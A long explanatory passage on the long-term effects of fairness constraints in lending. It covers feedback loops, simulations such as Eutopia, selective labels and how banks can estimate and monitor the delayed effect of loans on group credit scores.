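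Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to do well even if the hardest cases become more common. In practice, it minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a cut-off. If η is 0.5, a person with a loss of 0.2 counts for nothing, one with a loss of 0.7 counts for 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 counts for 1. The method does not need the protected attribute. In the simulation with two groups, it kept accuracy at about 80%.

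Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on software that suggests the next word, using ratings from online workers who retyped tweets. For tweets in African-American English, the share of workers who would keep using the software rose from about 70% to 85%. But they call it unsuitable for loans, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

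### Retraining on the results of past decisions

A model can also go wrong because the decision-maker collects more data about some people than about others. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from policing. If a police force sends more officers to one area, it records more incidents there, and a model trained on those records then directs even more officers there.

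In lending, the loop can exclude applicants who would be profitable. Suppose a bank breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and 85% of a certain type of applicant in group A would repay. The bank doesn't know this rate, so it makes 10 trial loans and stops lending to them if fewer than 8 are repaid. It has an 18% chance of stopping by mistake. If group A were larger and the bank made 200 trial loans with the same 80% cutoff, that chance would be only about 2%.

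If a bank underestimates how likely group A is to repay and stops lending to it, the bank will not discover the mistake, because it no longer makes the loans that would reveal it. If it overestimates a group, it keeps lending, sees the defaults, and corrects its estimate. A constraint that forces the bank to keep lending to group A can therefore correct an estimate that is too low, but if the estimate was right, the bank loses money on some bad loans.

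### Qualifications that respond to decisions

Decisions can also affect people's ability to repay. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models a population in which each person is either qualified or unqualified. A person's chance of being qualified next year depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the bank accepts them. At equilibrium, as many people become qualified each year as stop being qualified.

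Suppose 10% of a group's qualified members stop being qualified each year, whatever the bank decides. The table compares a case where a loan helps unqualified people, perhaps by paying for training, with one where easy credit weakens their incentive to improve.

| | Loan helps people qualify | Loan weakens the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of qualifying after a refusal | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of qualifying after a loan | 30% | 5% |
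| Long-run share qualified if the bank accepts 20% of the unqualified | 58% | 63% |
| Long-run share qualified if the bank accepts 50% of the unqualified | 67% | 56% |

A constraint that makes the bank accept more unqualified people in group A raises the long-run share in the first case and lowers it in the second. Zhang, Tu and colleagues likewise find that static constraints can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on what causes qualifications to change. A bank cannot use its selection rates or error rates to tell which case it is in.

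A gap can appear between groups that start out identical, even if every round of decisions is fair. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models college admissions over generations. The college admits qualified candidates first and gives equally qualified people the same chance in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds in every round.

Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 60 college places. By chance, 40 people in group A and 50 in group B are qualified, so group A gets about 27 places and group B about 33. If the next generation qualifies with a probability of 90% when the parent went to college and 30% otherwise, about 46 people in group A and 50 in group B will be qualified, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 4. Chance repeatedly creates new gaps, especially in small groups, but they shrink over later generations.

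These gaps stop fading if the leading group gets even a slight extra advantage, for example from better social networks. If everyone in that group has a 3-point higher chance of qualifying, the gap in this example settles at nearly 5 points. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that reaching demographic parity once is not enough, because chance can open the gap again.

### Conclusions that reverse after more rounds

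D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated repeated lending to two groups. According to Palit and colleagues' summary, a lender that satisfied equal opportunity in each round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while one that only maximised profit did not. In Liu and colleagues' earlier one-round simulation on the 2003 credit scores, equal opportunity caused no active harm. The simulations differ in their details, but the later one shows that a constraint can cause no active harm in one round and still do harm over time.

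The reversal can also go the other way. In the one-round model's example population, a loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying lowers their score by 37.5 points on average. If the bank lends to the same person every year until they default, each repayment adds 75 points and moves them up one row of the table, raising their chance of repaying to 70%, then 85%, then 95%. A default removes 150 points and ends the lending.

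| Years of lending | Average total change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −37.5 |
| 2 | −33.8 |
| 3 | −19.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +17.7 |

After five years, the rule that did active harm in the first round has raised the average score. But half of these borrowers default on their first loan and end up 150 points down, while 27% repay all five loans and end up 375 points ahead.

The gain also depends on the bank no longer lending to people once they default. A constraint that made it keep lending to them would lower their scores further.

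### The Eutopia simulator

In Eutopia, a July 2026 simulator by Palit and colleagues, lending also affects who applies. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census records. Men start about $13,000 richer on average. A typical loan is $30,000. When a borrower repays, the lender earns 18% of the loan and the borrower's wealth rises by 17% of it. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan. People apply more often when their group is richer than average and when the lender has recently approved others in the group.

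The lender learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and its algorithm accounts for how its decisions will change the population. Each version of the lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then lent for 3,000 more. Palit and colleagues repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table shows means and standard deviations, with wealth in thousands of dollars and profit in millions of the same units.

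| Lender's objective | Profit | Final wealth gap | Men's growth in wealth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 ± 0.19 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with an equal-opportunity constraint | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a constraint on the wealth gap | 1.30 ± 0.97 | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 |
| Profit, minus a fixed penalty for the wealth gap | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 47 ± 82 | 1.05 |

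The equal-opportunity lender met its target almost at once, so the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint fell to its minimum within 40 episodes. It stayed there for most of the run, and the lender went back to maximising profit. The lender's final wealth gap was 94 lower than the unconstrained lender's, but the spread over 10 runs was 332, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This lender approved 65% of applications from both men and women. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received an average of 318 loans each and women 80. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked early at between 5% and 7%, then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%. Equal opportunity compares only people who apply, so the constraint did not require the lender to reach women who had stopped applying.

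The smallest gap, 47, came from a fixed penalty, which lets the lender accept any gap if the profit is high enough. Under this penalty, the lender approved nearly the same share of men and women and kept about two-thirds of the unconstrained profit, and both groups kept applying at similar rates. When Palit and colleagues instead enforced a limit on the gap, with a multiplier that rose and fell as needed, the gap ended at 72 and the lender kept only about a sixth of the unconstrained profit. The figure of 72 understates the gap, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. When the size of the gap is measured in each run and then averaged, it is 252.

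Much of the inequality comes from the way the simulator generates applications. When the lender approved everyone, the wealth gap between men and women ended at 3,263, because richer men applied more often and each repaid loan increased their wealth further. Wealth has no upper limit, so the gap depends almost entirely on how many more loans men received. Under equal opportunity, men received 238 more loans each than women. Borrowers repaid about 89% of loans, and each repayment added about 5.1 to a borrower's wealth, which gives a gap of about 1,080.

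A default does not hurt the borrower in Eutopia, so over-lending also cannot cause the harm that Liu and colleagues studied. Women fall behind in the simulator because they get too few loans. Palit and colleagues say their result reproduces the delayed impact of fairness, but the mechanism is different.

Men and women in Eutopia have the same average risk of default, because the simulator sets each person's risk by their wealth rank within their own group. If their average risks differed, closing the gap would probably cost the lender more.

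The size of the results also depends on how strongly the population responds to loans. With the constraint on the wealth gap, halving the response cut the average run-by-run gap from 252 to 96, while doubling the response raised it to 1,201, with a spread almost as large.

Palit and colleagues argue that a lender needs an algorithm that accounts for the population's response. Under the same constraint on the wealth gap, a standard algorithm without this feature did much worse, with a gap of 745 and a profit of 0.37 million. But soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, ended with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, better on both measures than the lender with the fixed penalty. Palit and colleagues chose not to use it as their main comparison because it settled on much the same cut-off whatever fairness objective they gave it. Its result still weakens their claim that a lender needs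 the special algorithm.

### Temporary parity in hiring

A constraint can also help through its effect on incentives. *A Short-Term Intervention for Long-Term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models workers who choose whether to invest in their skills and employers who judge them partly by their group's reputation. If a group has a poor reputation, its members have little chance of a good job, so fewer of them invest and the reputation persists.

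Suppose training costs a worker $10,000 and a job is worth $50,000. Employers distrust group A and hire 15% of its trained applicants and 5% of its untrained ones. Training raises the chance of a job by 10 points, which is worth $5,000, so nobody in the group trains. If a parity requirement leads employers to hire 50% of the trained applicants and 10% of the untrained ones, training is worth $20,000, which is more than it costs.

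Hu and Chen propose requiring equal selection rates only in a temporary labour market, where workers start out. Employers in the permanent market can still hire the people with the best records. As more workers in the disadvantaged group invest and do well, the group's reputation improves, and the requirement can eventually end. Under certain conditions, the new equilibrium leaves some people better off and no one worse off than the equilibria without the requirement.

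The policy depends on employers choosing carefully within each group. If they filled their quota from group A at random, a trained applicant would have no better chance than an untrained one, and the incentive to train would disappear.

### When a fairer rule lowers the lender's later losses

A lender may also benefit from a fairer rule. In November 2026, de Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues proved a theorem about when this happens. They consider rules that minimise

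(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on the original population, where λ is the weight on fairness. In the main version, unfairness is the higher of the two groups' refusal rates. As in their tests on the 2003 credit scores, they judge each rule by its second round. The theorem gives a condition under which every weight below some positive level is a bad choice, because a higher weight would be at least as good on both loss and unfairness in the second round and better on one of them.

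The condition concerns people in the disadvantaged group who are exactly at the lender's break-even point. Accepting them must leave them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. If the lender counts only its profits and losses on loans, the benefit per person is

cost of a default × (chance of repaying after a first repayment − break-even chance)

In the running example, a default costs 4 units and the break-even chance of repayment is 80%. If a repayment raises a borrower's chance of repaying next time to 90%, the benefit is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 units. The condition therefore holds whenever a repayment makes the next one more likely.

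The results of the 2003 test agreed with the theorem. The thresholds that were poor choices in that test correspond to fairness weights below about 0.09 when a repayment added 37.5 points, 0.19 when it added 75, and 0.27 when it added 150.

These comparisons leave out the lender's first-round loss, which grows quickly as a borrower's chance of repaying falls further below break-even. Suppose repaying one loan raises any borrower's chance of repaying the next by 10 percentage points. Counting only the second round, the lender in the running example gains from lending to anyone whose initial chance of repaying is above 70%, but that threshold rises to about 76% when both rounds are counted.

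The theorem gives less support to demographic parity, which a lender can also satisfy by refusing more people in group B. The parity version of the theorem also requires that the lender's gains from group A outweigh its losses from group B, and that group A not end up with the lower refusal rate. The parity version of the 2003 test failed the first condition. The case is therefore stronger for lending more to group A than for equalising refusal rates by any means.

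The same condition explains why a lender that counts mistakes instead of money can gain from its borrowers' decline, as in de Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues' extreme case. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost 1 and a refusal leaves a score unchanged. The break-even chance is then 50%, and the benefit of accepting someone at that point is

0.5 × (chance after a repayment − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 − chance after a default)

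If a repayment changes nothing and a default lowers the chance to 20%, the benefit is still 0.15, and all of it comes from borrowers who have defaulted. A bank that trains with the reduction should therefore track its borrowers' scores as well as its own error rate.

### The price of fairness in one round and in many

The theorem above looks one round ahead. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask what happens over many rounds. They define fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending, so their results do not apply directly to equal selection rates. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the best fair rule gives up, in the worst case:

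price of fairness = 1 − (profit of the best fair rule ÷ profit of the best rule)

In a single round, this price can be close to 100%, even if the groups are nearly identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and everyone is a bad risk except 10 people in group A. The most profitable rule lends only to those 10. If the bank must not let the gap in mean scores grow, and will not make loans that harm both itself and the borrower, it can't lend to anyone. It gives up all of its profit, a price of 100%, although that profit would have come from only 10 loans.

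Jabbari and Wang show that the price can become small over many rounds if the bank invests in borrowers. The bank lends to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people it loses money on at first, and keeps lending to those who repay. In the running example, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying costs the bank half a unit in the first year. If each repayment moves the borrower up one row, as before, the bank is ahead by the third year.

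The proof requires strong assumptions. Everyone the bank lends to must be very unlikely to default, and each repayment must cut the risk of default by at least two-thirds. In the running example, the first repayment cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, which is not enough. But in a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds that did not meet the second assumption, the investment policy still reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies with limits on the gap.

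Under this policy, the bank also refuses anyone whose score is expected to fall after a single loan. In the example population, it would lend to 30% of group A and 80% of group B, a difference of 50 percentage points. The people refused in group A include those with a 50% chance of repaying, whose average score would rise over five years of lending. The bank would lose about 1.2 units on each of them over that time, so it would need a reason other than profit to lend to them.

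## Estimating the delayed effect from the data an institution has

The models in the last two sections assume that the bank knows how much a loan changes a borrower's score. In practice, the bank has to estimate this from records that show loan outcomes only for the people it accepted. The steps below are for bank staff or outside auditors who must judge a constrained lending rule. Five of the steps come before launch.

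### Step 1: Choose the outcome, the date and the people

Credit scores are convenient because credit bureaus already keep them, but they can miss much of what a loan does. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender that approved a random selection of applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Six to twelve months later, the applicants selected for approval had higher incomes, were more likely to have kept their jobs and were less likely to go hungry, but they also reported more depression and stress. After 15 to 27 months, more of them had a credit score, but the loans had no effect on the score itself.

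The bank should fix the measurement date in advance, because the estimated effect can depend on it. In the previous section's example of lending to the same people every year, the average score was down 37.5 points after one year and up 17.7 after five. Measuring before most loans fall due would also miss most of the defaults.

The estimated effect also depends on whose scores are averaged. In the worked example, when group A is 18% of the total, demographic parity raises its selection rate from 15% to 50% and leaves its mean score 6.4 points lower than the unconstrained rule would, a loss of 18 points per extra borrower. If the 6.4-point average covers only applicants, and half of group A never applies, the loss across the whole group is 3.2 points. The loss per extra borrower is the best guide to whether the added loans help the people who get them.

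### Step 2: Estimate what a loan changes

The effect of a loan is the difference between a borrower's later score and the score they would have had if the bank had refused the loan. Comparing accepted with refused applicants does not measure this effect, because the bank accepted the people it expected to do better.

People also choose whether to take a loan. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports the full results of the Missouri experiment on credit-building loans mentioned earlier. Among members who could sign up in the usual way, the credit scores of those who took the loan improved by 11 points relative to the scores of those who did not. But the randomized comparison showed no average effect, so the 11-point difference reflects who chose the loan.

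**Random acceptance.** In the South African experiment, loan officers sorted rejected applications into hopeless and marginal ones, and a computer randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The officers had a financial reason to avoid risk and approved only 53% of those selected. The analysis should still compare all selected applicants with all unselected ones, because comparing applicants by the officers' decisions would bring back the selection problem. Suppose the selected applicants end up with a mean score 5 points lower than the unselected ones, and only selected applicants get loans. The loans then lowered borrowers' scores by an average of about 5/0.53 = 9.4 points.

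A bank that is considering a constraint should run such a test on the people the constraint would add. In the worked population, these include people with a 50% chance of repaying. Lending to 100 of them would cost the bank an expected 150 units, as much as it earns on 150 repaid loans. Each borrower gains 75 points or loses 150, so the estimated average change would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the bank would learn that the true average is probably between −60 and −15. About 50 of the 100 borrowers would default, which is a good reason to keep the test small.

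**Natural experiments.** A bank with a strict cut-off can compare applicants just above it with those just below, who are almost the same apart from the decision. If the bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, it can also compare the applicants of lenient and strict officers. Suppose lenient officers approve 60% of applications and strict ones approve 50%. If the lenient officers' applicants end up with a mean score 2 points lower, each extra loan lowered the borrower's score by about 20 points on average.

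*High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2016) used both methods on data from a British high-cost lender. For the average applicant, taking a loan caused an immediate and permanent fall in credit score. For applicants near the cut-off, whose scores were already poor, taking a loan had no effect on the score. An estimate from one part of the score range may therefore be wrong for another, which matters because demographic parity can move a threshold far below the old cut-off.

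**Past policy changes.** The US Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in lower-income areas. *Does the Community Reinvestment Act improve consumers' access to credit?* (Conway, Glaser and Plosser, 2023) compared areas on either side of an eligibility cut-off, neighbouring census blocks, and areas whose eligibility changed. All three comparisons ruled out a significant effect on consumer borrowing, partly because mortgages had moved to banks from lenders the act does not cover. Likewise, a bank's 20 extra loans to group A could change little if the borrowers would have got the same loans elsewhere. In South Africa, by contrast, the refused applicants did not simply borrow from someone else.

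### What studies of real borrowers have found

The effect in Missouri averaged zero but varied widely among members. The credit union put $600 in a locked account and released it as the borrower made 12 monthly payments. It reported these payments to the credit bureaus like payments on any other loan. After six months, the estimated effect was +15 points for the third of members with the least existing instalment borrowing and −17 points for the third with the most. The second group fell behind more often, mainly on their other debts. A bank that recorded only payments on its own loan would miss much of this harm.

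*High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2021), the published version of the British study, finds that high-cost loans lowered borrowers' credit scores and the bank credit they later received, but did not affect their later repayment. The 2016 version had also reported more defaults. In the one-round model of Liu and colleagues, only a repayment or a default changes a borrower's score, but in the British study the borrowing itself seems to have lowered it.

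Benefits vary too. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, randomised loans to small-business owners in Manila whose credit scores were near the margin. The results did not support the usual argument that such loans raise profits, business size and household spending.

Very few studies provide this kind of evidence, and none of them tested a fairness constraint. No field experiment seems to have followed borrowers under both a constrained and an unconstrained lending rule. Gohar and colleagues base their survey's discussion of credit on Liu and colleagues' model, in which the changes in score are assumptions. The loans in the field studies were also unusual. The South African loans had a median size of $127 and an annual interest rate of 200%, so ordinary bank loans may have different effects.

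### Step 3: Deal with selective labels

A bank has selective labels when it learns outcomes only for the people it accepted. Under the original lending rule, it knows that 40 of its 50 borrowers in group A repaid, but not whether the 50 people it refused would have repaid. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

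The problem is worst for equal opportunity. Among accepted applicants, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, because the bank accepted everyone in that data who would repay. The measured gap is therefore zero under any rule the bank used. Demographic parity can be measured without outcomes, but estimating its delayed effect requires repayment data on the new borrowers, which the bank lacks because they come from people it used to refuse.

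*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) fills in the missing outcomes with a second model, which predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. Errors in these predictions can create an apparent gap between the groups or hide a real one. Suppose the model predicts that 20 of the 50 refused people in group A would repay, when the true number is 10. The bank then estimates group A's true positive rate as 40/(40 + 20) = 67% instead of 80%. If the prediction for group B is correct, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity exactly appears to miss it by 13 percentage points.

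The size of this bias depends on the share of a group the bank refuses and on the prediction error for the people it refuses. For equal accuracy across groups, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a limit if the estimated gap and the bias are each at most half that limit. For example, the true gap is at most 5 points if the estimated gap and the bias are each at most 2.5 points. The condition for equal opportunity is stricter.

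The bank cannot observe the prediction error among people it refuses, so the method estimates it from similar people whom the bank accepted at some point. The method gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the bank now refuses. If one policy accepts a certain type of applicant 10% of the time, the weight is proportional to 0.9/0.1 = 9. After five such policies, the chance that at least one would have accepted the person is 41%, so the weight falls to 0.9/0.41 = 2.2, and the smaller weight makes the estimate less erratic.

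The method requires overlap, meaning that anyone the bank might refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. It also assumes that the chance of repayment for a person with given features stays the same over time.

The algorithm, SELLF, combines these ideas with reinforcement learning. It penalises the estimated gap and discourages the lender from rejecting everyone of a certain type. Valdrighi and colleagues tested it in a lending simulation based on the 2003 credit scores, in which borrowers moved up one of ten score levels when they repaid and down one when they defaulted. Each lender started with 1,000 units.

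| Lender | Gap in true positive rates | Final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that use accepted applicants only | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that sees every outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three methods that used only accepted applicants behaved much like the profit-only lender because the gap they measured was always zero. SELLF closed most of the true gap but kept only about 40% of the profit. In a simulation of school admissions, SELLF left a gap of 12 points, well above the limit of 5, though the method given every outcome did no better.

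SELLF controls a gap between groups, partly by accepting riskier people. It does not limit the fall in borrowers' scores, so the bank still needs an outcome curve. It also learned over 500,000 simulated steps, far more trial and error than a bank could do on customers. Valdrighi and colleagues leave for later work a version that learns from past records.

A version that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance still kept the gap at about 5 points, so the method can tolerate some lack of overlap. But a bank with a fixed cut-off has no overlap below it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can then fail badly, even if lending does not change the population. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but the model cannot rate the 90% of people with one feature value higher than the other 10%. It rates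 everyone the same when trained on everyone, but when trained only on the accepted 10%, it moves the two ratings as far apart as it can and treats the other 90% as likely defaulters.

Their remedy is to set a lowest and a highest plausible repayment rate for refused people and train against the worst case in between. The same idea works for delayed effects. If the plausible repayment rate for one type of applicant is between 40% and 60%, a loan changes their score by between −60 and −15 points on average, so the bank knows that lending to them does harm. If the range is 60% to 80%, the change is between −15 and +30 points, so the loan could do harm or good, and the bank needs a test like the one in step 2.

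An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion without assuming anything about refused applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure fairness by the gap in selection rates and accuracy by the error rate. They give a test of whether an existing rule could be among the best available. If it could not, they construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

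### Step 4: Draw the outcome curves with their uncertainty

The bank can now draw each group's outcome curve. To show the uncertainty, it can resample its data 1,000 times, redraw the curve each time and shade the middle 95% of the results. It should also recalculate the constrained rule in each sample, because the rule's selection rate depends on the same estimates.

A small error in one number can change the verdict. In the worked population, demographic parity at a 50% selection rate means that 33.75% of group A repays and 16.25% defaults. With a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, the mean changes by

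75 × 0.3375 − 150 × 0.1625 = +0.9

The result turns negative if a default lowers a borrower's score by more than 156 points, which is only 4% above the estimate. The table shows errors of 10% in each direction.

| Points lost on a default | No constraint, accepts 15% | Demographic parity, accepts 50% | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | +7.6 | +3.4 | 61% |
| 150 | +7.3 | +0.9 | 52.5% |
| 165 | +7.1 | −1.5 | 47% |

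If the loss varies between defaulters with a standard deviation of 60 points, 100 observed defaults give a standard error of 6 points for the mean loss, which is as large as the margin between improvement and active harm. Halving the standard error requires 400 defaults.

The conclusion about relative harm is much firmer. Demographic parity would leave group A better off than the unconstrained rule only if a default lowered a borrower's score by less than 106 points, nearly a third below the estimate. The bank could therefore be confident that demographic parity leaves group A worse off than the unconstrained rule would, but still not know whether the group's mean score will rise or fall.

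### Step 5: Simulate several rounds and vary the assumptions

The curve covers one round. For later rounds, the bank has to simulate how people respond, and it should find out which assumptions most affect the result before spending money on better estimates. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The user describes the decision system, the ways people might respond and a measure of unfairness. The tool simulates each combination of settings many times, until the average result is stable. It then fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-term unfairness comes from each setting and each pair of settings.

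| Case study | Combinations | Result over time | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, Black and white applicants | 768 | Gap in selection rates rose by 3.2 points on average | Whether the lender maximised profit or enforced equal opportunity (77% of the variation) |
| Opioid risk scores, men and women | 168 | Gap in mean risk rose from 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of prediction model (97%) |
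| Predictive policing, city districts | 105 | Inequality in police allocation rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes police discover outside predicted hotspots (69%) |

In the lending study, unfairness increased less under the profit-maximising lender. The next most influential setting was how heavily the bank weighed a default against a repayment, which explained 9% of the variation on its own and another 9% in combination with the type of lender. The number of points a borrower lost on a default explained only 1.4%.

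This may not contradict step 4, where the same number determined whether the result was improvement or harm. She and colleagues measured the gap in selection rates, not the mean score of the disadvantaged group, and tried losses of only 16 to 40 points. A bank has to repeat the analysis with the outcome it chose in step 1.

Their measure also subtracts the initial gap. A lender whose gap stays at 30 points has an increase of zero, while one whose gap goes from 0 to 5 points has an increase of 5. The profit-maximising lender's advantage therefore does not mean that its gap was smaller.

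She and colleagues did not check the simulations against real events, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They found the lending and policing results consistent with earlier theoretical work, but the lending study used the same credit data as that work. A bank can therefore use the simulations to decide where to look for delayed effects, but not to estimate how large those effects will be.

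Varying many assumptions can be quick. For lending, 33 well-chosen combinations took 6 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours for all 768, and gave nearly the same ranking of the settings. A bank could add settings for the loss from a refusal, the chance that a refused person applies again, and the effect of a loan on later applications.

### Step 6: Monitor people as well as decisions

After launch, the bank should track these figures separately for each group:

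| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Applications per 1,000 people in the group | Whether people have stopped applying |
| Scores of new applicants | Whether the outcome curve is out of date |
| Selection rates, and repayment by score | Whether the rule still meets its constraint and the repayment estimates still hold |
| Later scores of borrowers and refused applicants | The delayed effect itself |
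| Missed payments on other debts | Whether the loan has overstretched the borrower |

Equal selection rates can hide a shortage of applications, as with women in the Eutopia simulator. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply in the first year and the bank accepts half of each. If only 600 people from group A apply the next year and the bank still accepts half of each group, the selection rates match, but group A gets 300 loans instead of 500. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a model from 2025 in which the demand for loans and the mix of applicants respond to the lender's policy. Applications can also fall for harmless reasons, such as less need for credit, so the bank may have to ask people why they did not apply.

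To follow refused applicants, the bank needs data from a credit bureau. Burke and colleagues obtained scores through "soft" checks, which do not affect the score. The bank should also keep accepting a few randomly chosen applicants below its threshold. Otherwise its estimates for refused people will rest on increasingly old data.

She and her colleagues suggest comparing results after launch with the simulation's assumptions and updating any assumptions that don't match. The bank can decide in advance how far an estimate can move before it reconsiders a constraint. In the example population, it would reconsider demographic parity if its estimate of the credit score points a borrower loses by defaulting rose above 156.

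That estimate will take time. With 1,000 applicants a year from group A and a 50% selection rate, about 160 of each year's 500 borrowers would default, so the bank would need two and a half years of lending to observe 400 defaults. Missed payments and falling applications would show up sooner.

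## Training on the delayed effect itself

A bank that relies on monitoring learns that a constraint has harmed group A only after the loans have gone bad. If the bank already has an estimate of Δ(x), the average change in score that a loan causes for a borrower with score x, it can use the estimate when training the rule. The reduction can limit the fall in a group's mean score much as it enforces demographic parity. Other methods change the bank's objective, test a trained model against records of past outcomes, or aim for a fair state many years ahead.

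### A limit on the fall in a group's mean score

The requirement that group A's mean score must not fall is

−E[h(X) × Δ(X) | G = A] ≤ 0

The expectation is the group's average change in score, with refused applicants counted as zero. Neither Δ(X) nor membership in group A depends on the classifier, so the left-hand side is a weighted sum of the bank's decisions. This makes it linear in the classifier, so after rescaling it fits the form the reduction requires for constraints. Fairlearn does not include this constraint, but a bank could write it itself.

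The cost of accepting an applicant follows as it did for demographic parity. Accepting one member of group A changes the left-hand side by −Δ(X)/(n × p_A), where p_A is the group's share of the n applicants. Multiplying by the Lagrange multiplier λ and by n gives

cost of accepting a member of group A = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} − λ × Δ(Xᵢ)/p_A

The other costs stay the same. Suppose group A is 10% of the applicants, λ is 0.001, and a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points while a default lowers it by 150. The cost of accepting someone with a 50% chance of repaying, who would lose 37.5 points on average, rises by 0.375. For someone with a 95% chance, it falls by 0.64. If the classifier can use group membership, its threshold for group A rises from a 50% chance of repayment to 59%. A larger λ raises the threshold further, but never above two-thirds, where a loan leaves the borrower's expected score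 unchanged. Demographic parity, by contrast, lowers the cost of every loan to group A by the same amount, whatever the applicant's chance of repaying.

With these score changes, two repayments make up for one default, so the constraint requires at least two-thirds of group A's borrowers to repay. The reduction can keep one group's repayment rate above a fixed number, because multiplying through by the number of borrowers leaves a linear inequality. It cannot equalise repayment rates between two groups, because the classifier determines who borrows in each.

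*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) proposes a broader class of constraints for post-processing. The class includes the common fairness definitions and can also cover long-term effects, while accuracy remains the main objective.

### Demographic parity without a decline

A bank can impose the no-decline constraint together with demographic parity. In the one-round model's example, with 100 applicants in group A and 900 in group B, the most profitable common selection rate under demographic parity alone is 70%, which lowers group A's mean score by 6.6 points. Adding the no-decline constraint caps group A's rate at its harm threshold of 52.5%, and demographic parity then caps group B's rate at 52.5% too.

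| Rule | Selection rates, A and B | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15%, 70% | +7.3 | +40.1 | 389 |
| Demographic parity | 70%, 70% | −6.6 | +40.1 | 321 |
| Parity, and A must not decline | 52.5%, 52.5% | 0 | +32.9 | 308 |
| Parity, and A must do as well as with no constraint | 33%, 33% | +7.3 | +21.0 | 217 |

Group B bears most of the loss from protecting group A. The no-decline constraint prevents about 18 loans to people in group A who have a 50% chance of repaying. To keep the selection rates equal, the bank also refuses about 158 people in group B, each with an 85% chance of repaying. Group A avoids losing about 660 points in total, while group B gives up about 6,500. The bank loses 13 units of profit, or 4%.

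None of the loans that group B loses under the combined constraint go to group A. If the bank instead accepted 52.5% of group A and 70% of group B, group A would do just as well, group B's mean would be 7 points higher, and the bank would earn 39 more units. The only argument against this rule is the 17.5-percentage-point gap it leaves in selection rates. Someone who values equal rates for their own sake, perhaps as a public sign of equal standing, might accept the losses to group B and the bank, but the combined constraint is hard to defend as a way of helping group A.

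De Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues describe this as a choice between two theories of justice. They call the gap in refusal rates egalitarian and the higher of the two rates, which their main theorem uses, Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. A bank that combined the Rawlsian measure with the no-decline constraint would have no reason to cut group B's loans.

Equal rates may also cause harm over time. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* cites a 2022 result by Fu and co-authors that algorithms requiring "impact parity" can make everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms have less reason to invest in accurate models.

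### Why next year's selection rate is harder to constrain

A bank might prefer to constrain the selection rates that its rule will produce next year, after scores have changed. The reduction cannot do this directly. If h(x) is the probability of accepting someone with score x, and the bank uses the same rule in both years, group A's selection rate next year is

E[h(X) × (q(X) × h(X + 75) + (1 − q(X)) × h(X − 150)) + (1 − h(X)) × h(X) | G = A]

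where q(X) is the chance of repayment. Each term multiplies this year's decision by next year's, so the expression is quadratic in the rule.

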